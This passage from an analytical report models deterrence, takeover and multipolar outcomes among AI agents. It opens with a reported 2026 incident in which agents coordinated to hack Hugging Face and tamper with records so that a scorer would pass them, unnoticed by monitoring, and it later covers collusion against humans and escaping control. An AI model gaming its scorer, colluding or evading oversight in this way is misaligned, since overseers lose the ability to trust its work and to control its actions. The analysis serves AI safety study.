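The agents also organised themselves. One became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator. The agents developed conventions for vetoing or stopping work and for marking who owned it. They very rarely traded favours explicitly.

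Some agents risked their own tasks by running experiments to learn something useful to the group. This is the opposite of free-riding. If AI agents are willing to take such risks, a group of them might find it easier to punish an attacker than the theory suggests, but also easier to mount an attack. A penalty that falls on a few members may not deter a group whose members accept individual losses.

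The sacrifice may have been small, though. An agent that had seen the shared answers already expected the scorer to find this in its records and fail it, and recruiters told such agents that they would lose nothing by joining. A few agents kept to their own tasks, and Graber points out that an agent with a solvable task had something to lose by reading the board at all. Punishment can take away only what an agent still expects to have, a limit that also appeared on the last turn of Payne's games.

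Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, but nobody punished them during it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face, and Graber dates the first alert from OpenAI's monitoring to 19 July, about a week after activity on the board had died down. The incident is therefore evidence that a rule may not restrain agents when nobody seems to be enforcing it. We can't infer from it whether a real penalty would have.

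Hugging Face was also not a rival AI. It was not competing with the agents for anything, and they had no interest in disabling it permanently. Their actions could count as espionage, which is not an attack as defined here. Unlike these agents, an agent deciding whether to destroy a rival would have to consider retaliation from an equally capable opponent.

The review has limits. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and examined records from about 1,300 agents. The records were so long that the reviewers left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, although METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to the review's conclusions except where the review says so. On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to these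 terms and called for investigators as independent as those who examine transport accidents.

### A threshold for joining in

Graber used the record of the incident to model the decision to attack as a mean field game. In this type of game-theoretic model, each agent is one small member of a large population and responds to the population as a whole.

An agent in the model already has the right answer but doesn't know whether the scorer will check how it got it. Let π be the probability it gives to such a check. If the scorer checks, the agent will fail unless it can first alter the record, and an attack might allow it to do this. Let ψ be the rate at which it expects an attack to succeed in this way. If the scorer doesn't check, the answer will pass anyway, and the agent can only lose by attacking, because someone might catch it and shut it down. Let η be the rate at which it expects that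 to happen, which Graber calls the perceived hazard. For an agent that cares only about its own score, an attack is worthwhile when:

πψ > (1 − π)η

The hazard counts only in the case where the scorer doesn't check. In the other case the agent expects to score zero, so it has nothing to lose if someone catches it. Solving for π gives the threshold. No agent attacks unless:

π > η/(η + ψ + c)

The added term c is the value an agent places on helping the group find a way around the scorer. The table shows the threshold for hypothetical values, with ψ set to 0.1 per hour.

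| Perceived hazard per hour (η) | Threshold if the agent cares only about its own score (c = 0) | Threshold if it values helping the group equally (c = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 82% |

A greater fear of being caught raises the threshold, so fewer agents are sure enough of a check to attack. Loyalty to the group lowers the threshold. With c at zero, the hazard needed to deter an agent is ψ multiplied by the odds that the scorer checks, the same pattern as for the failure penalty. Deterring an agent that is 92 per cent sure of a check would take a hazard of 11.5 times ψ.

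A more credible audit therefore makes an attack more likely if agents think they can tamper with the evidence, so Graber prefers two other measures. The first, a form of deterrence by denial, is to keep the record where no agent can alter it. In the model, this prevents the attack at any belief short of certainty, provided agents see at least some risk in attacking. The second is to make detection more credible, for example with decoy passwords that no honest agent would use and that raise an alarm when used. Rival AI agents could protect themselves with similar decoys. But agents that watch others attack for days without consequences will probably stop worrying about decoys, so Graber thinks detection has to be real and visible at least some of the time.

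The model also accounts for how agents joined the attack. METR dates the start of the attack to 11 July, but its timeline of individual agents marks some as taking part earlier. For 32 hours from 9 July, the share of agents on the board taking part stayed at about 22 per cent. It then rose above 90 per cent in about 13 hours. Graber attributes this rise to a series of discoveries that agents posted on the board, each of which made tampering look easier, rather than to agents joining because others had, as in a bank run. In one of the best-fitting versions, with c at zero, six discoveries lower the threshold from 91 per cent to about 14 per cent. The agents that attack from the beginning are those almost certain of a check, and the others join as the threshold falls below their own level of belief.

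If this is right, most of the agents could have stopped being deterred because their chances of success improved, even if they gave the same weight to being caught. A penalty large enough to deter a rival AI today might likewise fail once the rival finds a better way to attack.

### What the model leaves out

Graber's model does not explain when the discoveries came, so he has to enter their timing from the record. A few coordinating agents and those working for them made the discoveries. When he lets the whole population make them instead, the model gets the timing wrong. A model of deterrence among AI agents might need to treat a few leading agents separately from the many that follow them.

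Nobody measured what the agents believed about the scorer or about their risk of being caught. Graber chose the spread of beliefs that made the model fit, and in one version those beliefs range from under 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Each of the three best versions still fails to match one of the six features of the record that he set out to match. The paper is a preprint that he prepared with substantial help from language models, but he has published the code so others can check the results.

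The model is harder to apply to the agents that stayed out. Late on 11 July, when participation was near its peak, 565 agents were on the board. Of these, 39 had never attacked and nine had attacked and then stopped. The model can't explain why an agent would stop, and it can explain one that never starts only by assuming that the agent doubted the scorer would check. But at least one agent, quoted on LessWrong, declined to take part because it judged the attack to be malicious. An agent like that doesn't need a penalty to deter it, but very few such agents were on the board when the attack peaked.

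## Whether deterrence makes a multipolar outcome more likely

A failed attack leaves its target alive, so preventing one doesn't save any AI agent. Costly failure can therefore reduce the number of attacks without much affecting how many agents survive. For it to make a multipolar outcome likelier, three premises have to hold:

- Agents attack less often when failure carries a penalty.
- Attacks are the main way for one agent to gain lasting control.
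- If several agents survive the first dangerous period, several will go on surviving.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are confident that, in more realistic models too, a multipolar outcome would be more likely when failed attackers lose more. They are probably right about the direction of the effect in most cases, but the effect can be much smaller than the fall in attacks suggests. The numbers below are again illustrations rather than estimates.

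### The attacks that a penalty stops

In a simple example, many leaders each face one rival in a separate contest. The leaders' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each would gain 50 points (V − N) by winning. If failure carries no penalty, every leader attacks and half succeed. If failure carries a penalty of 50 points, a leader attacks only when its chance of success is above 50 per cent. Half of the leaders then attack, and they succeed 75 per cent of the time on average, so 37.5 per cent of all leaders disable their rivals. The penalty halves the number of attacks but reduces takeovers by only a quarter.

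This is a selection effect. The leaders that hold back are those most likely to have failed. Only a quarter of them would have won, and the rest would have left their rivals in place anyway. Larger penalties have the same bias:

| Penalty for failure (L) | Leaders attack if their chance is above | Share that attack | Share that attack and win | Share that attack and fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
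| 50 | 50% | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 150 | 75% | 25% | 21.9% | 3.1% |
| 450 | 90% | 10% | 9.5% | 0.5% |

If a leader has only 50 points to lose, as in earlier examples, the last two rows can't be reached and takeovers can't fall below 37.5 per cent.

The result depends on the leaders' initial confidence. A penalty of 50 would cut takeovers from 30 to about 9 per cent if their chances of success ranged evenly from 0 to 60 per cent, but it would deter none of them if their chances ranged from 80 to 100 per cent.

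The chance of a unipolar outcome also depends on what the penalty does to a failed attacker. Suppose the rival destroys any leader whose attack fails. Half of the leaders still attack, but every attack now leaves a single survivor, which is the leader in 37.5 per cent of contests and the rival in 12.5 per cent. The chance of a unipolar outcome is therefore 50 per cent, the same as with no penalty. If the leader instead faced sanctions that it feared just as much but that left it able to defend itself, the chance would stay at 37.5 per cent. Destroying a failed attacker is thus a poor way to preserve both agents when there are only two, but with three or more, the others could do so and still leave a multipolar world.

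Another possible drawback of deterring a weak attack is that the leader can keep its plans secret and improve them. Had it attacked and failed, it would have used up some of its resources, revealed its methods and warned everyone else.

### Whether waiting helps the leader or the laggard

The leaders in these contests decide only once whether to attack, but a real agent could wait and attack later. Suppose the leader, A, can make only one attempt, and its chance of success is 40 per cent now and rises by five percentage points a month. With no penalty, A might attack at once to avoid losing its lead, and would probably fail. A penalty of 450 makes an attack worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 90 per cent, so A waits about ten months before attacking. By delaying the attack until it is much more likely to succeed, the penalty has made a unipolar outcome more likely.

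But the laggard, B, can use those months too. In the earlier timing example, with an attack time of 40 days, a defence time of 30 and a lag of 20, B's defence is ready ten days too late. If A delays its attack by more than ten days, B finishes its defence in time. A completed defence works perfectly in the timing model, so A can't then overcome it with a better attack.

When defences are imperfect, the effect of a delay depends on how capabilities grow. In the earlier example, both agents gain one unit of capability a month and B is two months behind. A's chance of success falls from 67 per cent in the fourth month to 60 per cent in the sixth, then keeps falling towards 50. A penalty of 75 is too small to deter A in the fourth month but is large enough from the sixth month on. If other agents could threaten sanctions worth 100 points for just the fourth and fifth months, the ordinary penalty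 would be enough to deter A after that.

If both agents instead doubled their capability every month, A's chance would stay at 80 per cent, deterring A would always take a penalty of 200, and B would gain nothing from a delay. Temporary deterrence can therefore have a lasting effect if the weaker agent is catching up in relative terms or has a defence nearly ready.

B also has to use the time. If it trusts the penalty to keep A away, it may put less into defence, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose strong defences hold A's chance of success to 20 per cent. With no penalty A attacks anyway, so B has a 20 per cent chance of losing everything. With a penalty of 50, B can let A's chance rise to 48 per cent and still expect A to hold back. But A might attack anyway because it doubts that the penalty will follow. If the chance of that is more than about 42 per cent, B is in more danger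 than with strong defences and no penalty.

B may not notice that its defences are poor, because a long peace looks the same either way. It would do better to keep both strong defences and a credible penalty. If A is 42 per cent likely to disregard the penalty, but B's defences hold A's chance of success to 20 per cent, the risk of a successful attack is about 8 per cent. Strong defences also reduce the penalty needed to deter A.

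### Routes to a single power without an attack

Even if deterrence prevented every attack, one agent could still gain lasting control, most simply by outgrowing the others. If A and B start out equal, and A grows by 10 per cent a month while B grows by 8 per cent, A will be three times as large as B after five years and nine times as large after ten. At some point B can no longer resist, and A may gain control without ever attacking.

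Millidge explains why an AI's lead might compound. Empires, companies and players of strategy games usually grow faster as they gain resources. Human organisations eventually slow down because their members pursue their own interests and find it hard to coordinate. The parts of a large AI might share the same goals and exchange information directly at computer speed, much faster than the one word a second or so that people exchange. An AI could therefore keep the advantages of size for much longer, and the first one might come to dominate the others without any single decisive moment.

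Millidge nevertheless thinks an outcome with several powers is more likely. To outpace its rivals by improving itself, a leader would have to double its capability in much less time than its lead lasts. He estimates that developers currently need about three to six months to train a successor to a leading model. The median lead among public models since 2024 has been about seven weeks. He also sees signs of diminishing returns, since developers have to double their training resources for each further fixed reduction in a model's prediction error. If diminishing returns slow the leader, its rivals can catch up. More chips and power plants would speed up progress, but they take months or years to build.

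He holds this view only weakly. An AI might learn new skills without retraining, or improve the software around its neural network far faster than it improves the network itself.

Rivals can also combine against a leader. If A has 40 units of power and three others have 20 each, A can beat any one of them but not all three. Millidge compares this to multiplayer strategy games, in which players ally against whoever is ahead and usually end up in two well-matched blocs. But to stop A from outgrowing them, the three would have to slow its growth, for example by refusing to sell it chips. A penalty for failed attacks doesn't slow A's growth, because A hasn't attacked anyone. Punishing A for its size might also provoke the war the penalty was meant to prevent.

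Deterrence can make slow methods of gaining control more useful. Millidge doubts that an AI could corner the market in computing power, or gain enough political influence to have its rivals banned, in a race that lasts only months. If deterrence prevented conflict for 20 years, a leading AI would have time to do both.

One agent could also take nearly everything by settling space, even if several powers remained on Earth. Millidge describes an AI that stops its rivals from launching self-replicating probes, perhaps by cutting off most of their energy. He expects defenders to have the advantage in wars across long distances in space, so whoever settles a region first would probably keep it. The AI would have to keep blocking its rivals for thousands or even millions of years, until its own settlements were secure.

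#### Mergers and agreements

Agents that deter each other may decide to unite. Suppose A and B each have 60 points but use ten of them to guard against the other. If they built a joint successor that served both sets of goals equally, each could save those ten points. Mergers between companies or countries are difficult because people can't combine their minds, but two AI agents might pool their knowledge, hardware and parts of their software. Each would still need to check that the successor didn't secretly favour the other.

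Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes two less deliberate ways for agents to unite. All sufficiently advanced agents might come to hold the same basic values, and would then act as one agency in his broad sense. Alternatively, a moral code might enforce itself by requiring its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents followed the code and could detect violations, the rest would have a selfish reason to join. A singleton formed in this way could still contain many agents with different aims, much as a liberal democracy does.

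In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers what could happen after several superintelligent systems already exist. The systems might unite by treaty to avoid wars and arms races and to share out the resources of space. Or a second technological leap might give one of them a decisive strategic advantage, and a penalty for failure would then do little to deter it.

A treaty between A and B would make the world unipolar if it set up an enforcer that neither could resist, because the enforcer would then be the only power. If A and B could each leave the treaty and defend themselves, there would still be two powers.

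#### A single power set up by people

Humans could also choose to have only one powerful AI. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* sketches several ways this might happen. In one, a nuclear-armed state secretly builds superintelligence first and can then demand anything of other countries. In another, the other states discover the project but settle for token concessions, which gives the leading state the extra months it needs to become dominant. In a third, the nuclear powers agree to build a single superintelligence together in one closely inspected complex of data centres. The essay classes this last case as multipolar because several nations share power, but it would be unipolar in this report's sense because there would be only one AI agent.

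The essay's rough estimates are a 17 per cent chance that one nation comes to dominate without a catastrophe, a 25 per cent chance that several nations share power without one, and a 58 per cent chance that humanity is destroyed or loses control. It treats mutual sabotage threats between nations as an intermediate stage that is unlikely to delay superintelligence by more than a few decades. These are one person's guesses about states, but deterrence could also be an intermediate stage for AI agents while their developers or governments negotiate over which systems to keep.

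War between AI agents might encourage people to set up a single authority. Bostrom points out that both the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of world wars. By preventing such a war, deterrence could remove one of the pressures towards a single authority, even though the penalty does not constrain what humans decide.

The more likely a single power is to emerge by some route other than attack, the less difference deterrence makes. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that one agent takes over by attacking and, if that doesn't happen, a 30 per cent chance that a single power emerges in some other way. The total chance of a unipolar outcome is then 58 per cent. If deterrence halves the chance of a takeover by attack, the total falls to 44 per cent. If the chance of the other routes is 80 per cent instead of 30, the same halving reduces the total only from 88 to 84 per cent.

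### How long several powers can last

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a single round of actions, which they consider reasonable if the first encounter between two agents is likely to settle whether one disables the other. But if both survive, either could attack later. A multipolar world can therefore become unipolar at any time, whereas a singleton might be permanent. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could use surveillance and other security technology to prevent challengers from emerging.

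Small risks therefore add up. If there is a 1 per cent chance in each period that one agent takes over, the chance that several powers still exist after 100 periods is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The table shows how much a lower risk would raise that chance.

| Risk of takeover per period | Several powers remain after 100 periods | Several powers remain after 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
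| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |

If deterrence halves a constant risk from 1 to 0.5 per cent per period, several powers last 200 periods on average instead of 100, but they still almost certainly give way to a single power eventually. A period might also be short for AI agents. If their relative strength changed enough each week to create a new opportunity for attack, 100 periods would be less than two years.

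The result is different if the risk keeps falling. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent and each period's risk is 5 per cent smaller than the last, so the second period's risk is 0.95 per cent. The risks over all periods add up to about 20 per cent, and there is an 82 per cent chance that several powers last indefinitely. If deterrence halves the risk in every period, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. Deterrence then permanently changes the outcome in some worlds instead of only delaying it.

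The risk could fall if agents fixed most of the flaws in their software, spread their copies over more places, or learned to monitor each other's preparations. It could also fall if technology matured, because a leader would then be less likely to discover a weapon that nobody else could stop. If Millidge is right about war in space, agents that had settled distant regions might be almost impossible to conquer, so the most dangerous period would come before they spread out. A second technological leap of the kind Bostrom describes could raise the risk again at any point, and so could a long peace, if the agents meant to punish attackers lost the will or the means to do so.

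The history of nuclear deterrence is too short to show whether rivals can coexist for centuries. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseen happened, the twentieth century would end with humanity extinct, reduced to barbarism or united under a single government. None of these happened, and rival nuclear powers have avoided a nuclear war with each other in the 77 years since the Soviet Union's first test in 1949. That record is strong evidence against a constant annual risk of 5 per cent, since the chance of avoiding war for that long would then have been only about 2 per cent. But at a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 46 per cent, so the record doesn't rule out a risk of that size.

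Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He sees a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. But the number of powers hasn't always fallen. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires broke up. Bostrom also expects some technologies, such as cryptography, to make central control harder.

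His view is compatible with Millidge's, because Millidge is mainly concerned with the first years or decades after very capable AI arrives. A reader commenting on *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* combines the two ideas and suggests that a multipolar world may well become unipolar within decades or centuries.

### Whether two powers are more stable than many

Political scientists have long disagreed about how the number of great powers affects stability. Waltz argued that two are safer than several because each of two superpowers knows its main opponent, watches it closely and responds to any gain it makes. Each can also keep up with the other through its own efforts instead of depending on allies. With several great powers, a state may misjudge who threatens it, leave others to resist an aggressor, or follow a reckless ally into war.

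Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer (1964) took the opposite view in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*. Additional powers create more possible relationships, so two states that quarrel over one issue may need each other on another. States also have limited attention. A state with four rivals can give each only a quarter of it on average, which may be too little to sustain an escalating conflict. When a state with several rivals builds more weapons, each rival can assume that only some are meant for it, so arms races should be slower.

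Both arguments need adjusting for AI agents. An agent that can run thousands of copies of itself may have enough attention for every rival, which weakens one of Deutsch and Singer's main points, that having more rivals leaves less attention for each. Waltz's case for two powers is stronger in one respect, because it is easier to tell who carried out an attack when there are only two agents. But with two agents, there is no third agent to sanction an attacker, and one successful attack leaves only one agent.

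Part of the disagreement is about what stability means. A world can be violent and still keep several powers for a long time. Suppose every pair of agents has a 1 per cent chance per period of a fight in which one disables the other, with at most one such fight in any period. Two agents last 100 periods on average before one disables the other. Five agents form ten pairs, so the first agent is disabled after ten periods on average, but it takes 160 on average to get down to a single agent. For most of that time, only two are left. Starting with ten agents would raise the average to 180.

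Each extra agent in this example thus adds some durability, but less than the one before, because it also creates more possible fights. Deutsch and Singer similarly concluded that multipolar systems of states last longer than bipolar ones but still eventually destroy themselves.

New powers could replace those that are lost. Europe had several great powers for about three centuries, partly because some rose as others declined. If developers kept releasing agents that could quickly match the existing ones, a group of five might stay at five despite occasional losses. However, the surviving agents would have a reason to stop newcomers, and they could do so without attacking anyone by buying up the chips the newcomers needed.

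The historical evidence is limited because the Cold War is the only modern example of a world with two superpowers. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 because of its own economic and political problems, leaving the United States as the only superpower. Nuclear deterrence had worked in the sense that neither side had attacked the other, but it could not prevent the breakup. An AI agent could likewise disappear because its developer ran out of money or shut it down.

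### When deterrence changes more than the timing

A penalty for failed attacks is most likely to preserve several AI powers when the leader is unsure of winning and the laggard will soon be safe from attack. Suppose the risk that one power takes over by attacking is 1 per cent a year for 20 years, then falls to zero once everyone's defences are complete. The probability that several powers survive those 20 years is 82 per cent. If deterrence halves the annual risk, the probability rises to 90 per cent, and the improvement is permanent unless a single power emerges in some other way.

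Now suppose that the risk of attack is 1 per cent a year and never disappears, and that there is another 1 per cent chance each year that one agent outgrows the rest, several merge or people choose a single system. If deterrence halves the risk of attack, the total risk falls from 2 to 1.5 per cent a year. The multipolar period then lasts about 67 years on average instead of 50, but a single power still replaces it eventually.

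Deterrence may delay the leader only briefly if the leader's chance of success is rising. The delay would lead to a lasting change only if the other agents used it to complete their defences and also had some way to limit a leader that kept growing without attacking anyone. The penalty does not by itself ensure either condition.

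## Whether deterrence among AI agents makes humans safer

Even a multipolar period that ends in a single power would be worth prolonging if people were safer while it lasted. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think they would be, and offer a thought experiment. Suppose each new AI agent has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with human interests. If one agent defeats all the others, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of agents survives, about a tenth will be aligned, so people will almost certainly have some powerful allies. The 10 per cent figure, like the other numbers in this section, is an illustration, not an estimate.

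### How many allies people would need

If each of ten agents independently has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The chance that at least two are aligned is 26 per cent, and the chance that at least three are is 7 per cent, which is worse than the 10 per cent chance people would have with a single agent.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that people may survive if a "critical mass" of agents is aligned, but they don't say how large it must be. The table shows the chance of reaching three possible levels:

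| Number of agents | At least 5% aligned | At least 10% aligned | At least 30% aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 65% | 7% |
| 100 | 98% | 55% | practically 0% |

A larger population makes it more certain that the aligned share will be close to 10 per cent. That is good for people if they need only 5 per cent of agents to be aligned, and disastrous if they need 30 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein raise the possibility that every additional agent makes people safer, but this can hold only if the share people need is smaller than the share developers manage to align.

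How power is distributed among the agents matters more than how many agents there are. Suppose one agent holds 55 per cent of all power and nine others hold 5 per cent each. The chance that humans have at least one ally is still 65 per cent, but the chance that their allies hold at least 30 per cent of the power is only about 10 per cent, because it depends almost entirely on whether the largest agent is aligned. A multipolar world in which one agent holds most of the power can therefore be about as risky for humans as a unipolar one.

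The thought experiment also leaves out how much harm a single hostile agent could do. If any misaligned agent could release a pathogen that nobody could stop, people would be safe only if every agent were aligned. If each of ten agents independently had a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that all ten were aligned would be about 35 per cent, so people would be much safer with one agent. Having several agents is most attractive when each is unlikely to be aligned and the aligned ones can protect people from the rest.

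### When agents share the same flaw

The 65 per cent figure also assumes that each agent's alignment is independent of the others'. But developers use similar training methods and much of the same data, and several agents may run on the same model. A flaw that makes one of them misaligned could easily affect the rest. More generally, nobody knows how hard alignment is. If it is easy, most agents may be aligned, and if it is hard, perhaps none will be, so a world with exactly one friendly agent in ten might be quite unlikely.

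Suppose there is some probability that a shared cause makes all ten agents aligned or all ten misaligned, with a 10 per cent chance that they are aligned. Otherwise, their alignment is independent as before.

| Probability of a shared cause | At least one agent aligned | At least three aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 7% |
| 50% | 38% | 9% |
| 90% | 16% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

When a shared cause is certain, ten agents are no safer than one. Correlation slightly helps people who need three aligned agents as allies, because aligned agents then come in groups, but their odds are never better than with a single agent.

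Making agents more varied, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend as a protection against attack, would also reduce the correlation. But they warn that developers might not be able to align very different agents with a single strategy. Suppose variety made the alignment of ten agents fully independent but halved each one's chance of being aligned from 10 to 5 per cent. The chance of at least one ally would be 40 per cent, and the chance of at least three would be about 1 per cent. With ten identical agents, both chances would be 10 per cent. So whether variety helps people again depends on how many allies they need.

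### Why peace between AIs might leave people out

Agent A may leave agent B alone because an attack could fail and B could retaliate. People might be much easier to overpower. Suppose A has a 99 per cent chance of seizing the land and power stations that people use, and would gain 5 points if it succeeded. If A were penalised only for failing, the penalty would have to be at least 495 points to deter it. If people couldn't impose even a small penalty, A's peace with B wouldn't protect them.

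Deterrence between A and B could make people a more tempting target. If neither agent can safely take resources from the other, taking undefended human property may be the easiest way left to grow. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided fighting each other directly during the Cold War, but they armed opposing sides in other countries' wars.

A and B might also act together against people. Suppose each controls 40 per cent of the world's resources and people control the remaining 20. If A and B went to war, each would have an even chance of winning everything, but the war would destroy a fifth of the resources, so each could expect 40 per cent on average. By splitting what people have, each could get 50 per cent without fighting the other. In Jackson and Nei's model of alliances, any two of three equal powers could defeat the third, and people might be much weaker than either agent.

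*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats collusion as a separate danger from conflict and from failures to coordinate. One of its case studies is algorithmic collusion in the German retail petrol market. When pricing programs stop undercutting each other, the stations avoid a price war and drivers pay more. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also cooperated, without being asked to, at an outsider's expense.

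Goldstein describes how cooperation among AI systems might develop into something like a government. They could begin by going on strike against the companies that use their labour, then pool money for research and agree on ways to make joint decisions. Later they might pay for police forces to protect them from rogue humans and rogue AIs. These forces could grow strong enough to resist attacks from small states.

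Such a force could also deter AI agents from attacking each other, but one strong enough to punish a victorious attacker might also be strong enough to defeat people. It might treat a human attempt to shut down a dangerous agent as an attack on one of its members. A penalty that protected AI agents from humans as well as from each other could therefore make people less safe.

People could also lose power without any AI attacking them. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists this among several catastrophic risks from AI. Even if every system does what its users intend, competition may push people to hand more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer control the institutions they depend on. Deterrence prevents attacks but leaves this competition in place. A company that waited for human approval of every important decision could still lose business to one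 that didn't.

### Coalitions and protectors

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that people might still have influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics. Suppose A and B each have 45 units of power and people have 10. The agent people join will be stronger, so both have a reason to treat them well. But if A had 55 units and B had 35, people couldn't change which side was stronger. Their influence could also disappear as the agents grew. If A had 450 units, B had 430 and people still had 10, the gap between the agents would be twice what people could contribute.

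People would keep more influence if they controlled something that neither agent could replace quickly, such as chip factories, and could stop either agent from seizing it. Their bargaining position is strongest when the agents are evenly matched, which may also be when the agents fear each other most.

An aligned agent, C, could protect people more directly by punishing anyone who harmed them. C would still be there after A had attacked people, so it could punish A whether or not the attack succeeded. A penalty of about 5 points, instead of 495, would then be enough to deter the attack described above. C would also have less reason to leave punishment to others, because it would care about the victims. For these reasons, one capable ally might be enough to protect people, even among many hostile agents.

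A heavy penalty for failed attacks helps if it keeps A from disabling C, the aligned agent, first. But the same penalty protects misaligned agents from C, which may want to stop a dangerous rival before it becomes too strong. If only one agent in ten is aligned, nine of the ten agents the penalty protects are potential threats to people. The penalty could still be worthwhile, since C may need the protection more than the misaligned agents do if alignment has made it slightly less capable.

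People might also be able to impose a penalty themselves. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) suggests an emergency system that would cripple the production of cutting-edge AI chips if AIs tried to take over. Losing that production could be a heavy loss for the AIs but only a modest one for people, because most ordinary computing uses other hardware. Like C's retaliation, the system would punish a successful attack as well as a failed one, so it wouldn't need to be very destructive. But AIs could stockpile chips beforehand or disable the system at the start of their attack.

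### Giving AI agents a stake in peace

Salib and Goldstein put most of their hope in trade. They want AI systems to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Under present law, AI systems are the property of the companies that make them, and those companies can delete or retrain a misaligned system whenever they like. An AI that expects this has little to lose, so the threat of further punishment hardly deters it. In the terms used earlier, the value of not attacking (N) is very low.

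A peace treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because if AIs broke it by destroying humanity, no court would be left to enforce it and perhaps no one would be left to bring a claim. A court could, however, hold either side to a smaller bargain, such as an AI inventing a vaccine in return for some computing time.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, people and AIs each get 3,000 points if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Enforceable contracts let them trade repeatedly, and each exchange is worth 3 points to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking a peaceful opponent. Neither side can know in advance which exchange will be the last, because each would then have a reason to attack when they reached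 it.

The model leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein think would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. That is true only if the discounting is very slight. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, all future trade is worth only 3,000 points in total, however long it lasts. The total exceeds 5,000 only if the reduction is less than 0.06 per cent per exchange. Heavy discounting can make AI agents less interested in conquest, but it could therefore also make them less interested in trade, especially if most of the gains from an attack came quickly.

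Each side's choice also depends on what it expects the other to do. Even if trade is worth more than conquest, it is worth nothing to a side that the other is about to destroy. Suppose a lifetime of trade is worth 10,000 points to each side. An AI then does better by trading as long as it thinks people are less than 83 per cent likely to attack. If trade is worth only 5,500 points, the threshold falls to 33 per cent. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights would help here too, because it would show them that people meant to cooperate.

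There is some evidence that trade between human groups makes them more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review in which about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as found the opposite. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases both sides still needed human workers and customers.

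AIs might stop needing humans. Comparative advantage can make human work worth paying for even if AIs are better at everything, but this depends on which resources AIs are short of. If they are short of chips, it may make sense to hire people to maintain servers and save the chips for harder work, since people don't need advanced chips to live. But people do need energy, so if AIs are short of that, humans compete with them for it. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

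Their model has only two sides, humans and AIs. With several AI agents, agent A could buy much of what it needs from agent B, so it might lose little if trade with people ended. A might also worry about falling behind B if it spent resources on human workers. But if B refused to deal with anyone who broke contracts, A would also lose its trade with B if it robbed people. Human property would then have some of the protection that agents gave each other's property, but only if B cared how A treated people.

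Rights could also make an AI more dangerous by letting it earn money to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would therefore not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities secret. They would set fines according to how much an offence helped an AI escape control, even if the offence had harmed nobody yet. They argue that rights are still more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it, because in their model AIs strong enough to threaten people, but not to defeat them easily, will almost certainly attack if they have no rights.

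Whether granting AIs rights makes people safer depends heavily on how likely an early war would be without those rights. Suppose people would lose 50 points on average in an early war and 100 in a later war against a stronger AI. Suppose also that granting rights reduces the chance of an early war to 5 per cent but creates a 10 per cent chance of a later one. The expected loss with rights is then 12.5 points. If the chance of an early war without rights is 90 per cent, the expected loss without them is 45 points, and granting them is clearly worthwhile. If that chance is only 20 per cent, the expected loss without rights is 10 points, so granting them makes people slightly worse off.

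### How the threats themselves could harm people

Retaliation between AI agents may hurt people who have nothing to do with the conflict. If agent A's attack on agent B fails and B retaliates by destroying the power stations that supply A's data centres, nearby homes and hospitals may lose electricity too.

A penalty can make failed attacks both rarer and more harmful. In the earlier example of leaders with evenly spread chances of success, a penalty of 50 points reduced the share of contests that ended in a failed attack from a half to an eighth. If failed attacks were the only danger to people, the penalty would make people safer as long as each failed attack did less than four times as much harm as before. Sanctions would probably meet that condition, but a long war between the agents might not.

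Staying ready to retaliate also takes resources. Suppose the world generates 100 units of electricity, people need 20, and each of two agents can use 35. That leaves ten to spare. If each agent then wants ten more units to guard against the other, demand exceeds supply by ten, and the electricity that people use becomes worth taking. An arms race between AIs could therefore produce the energy shortage that makes trade with people unattractive.

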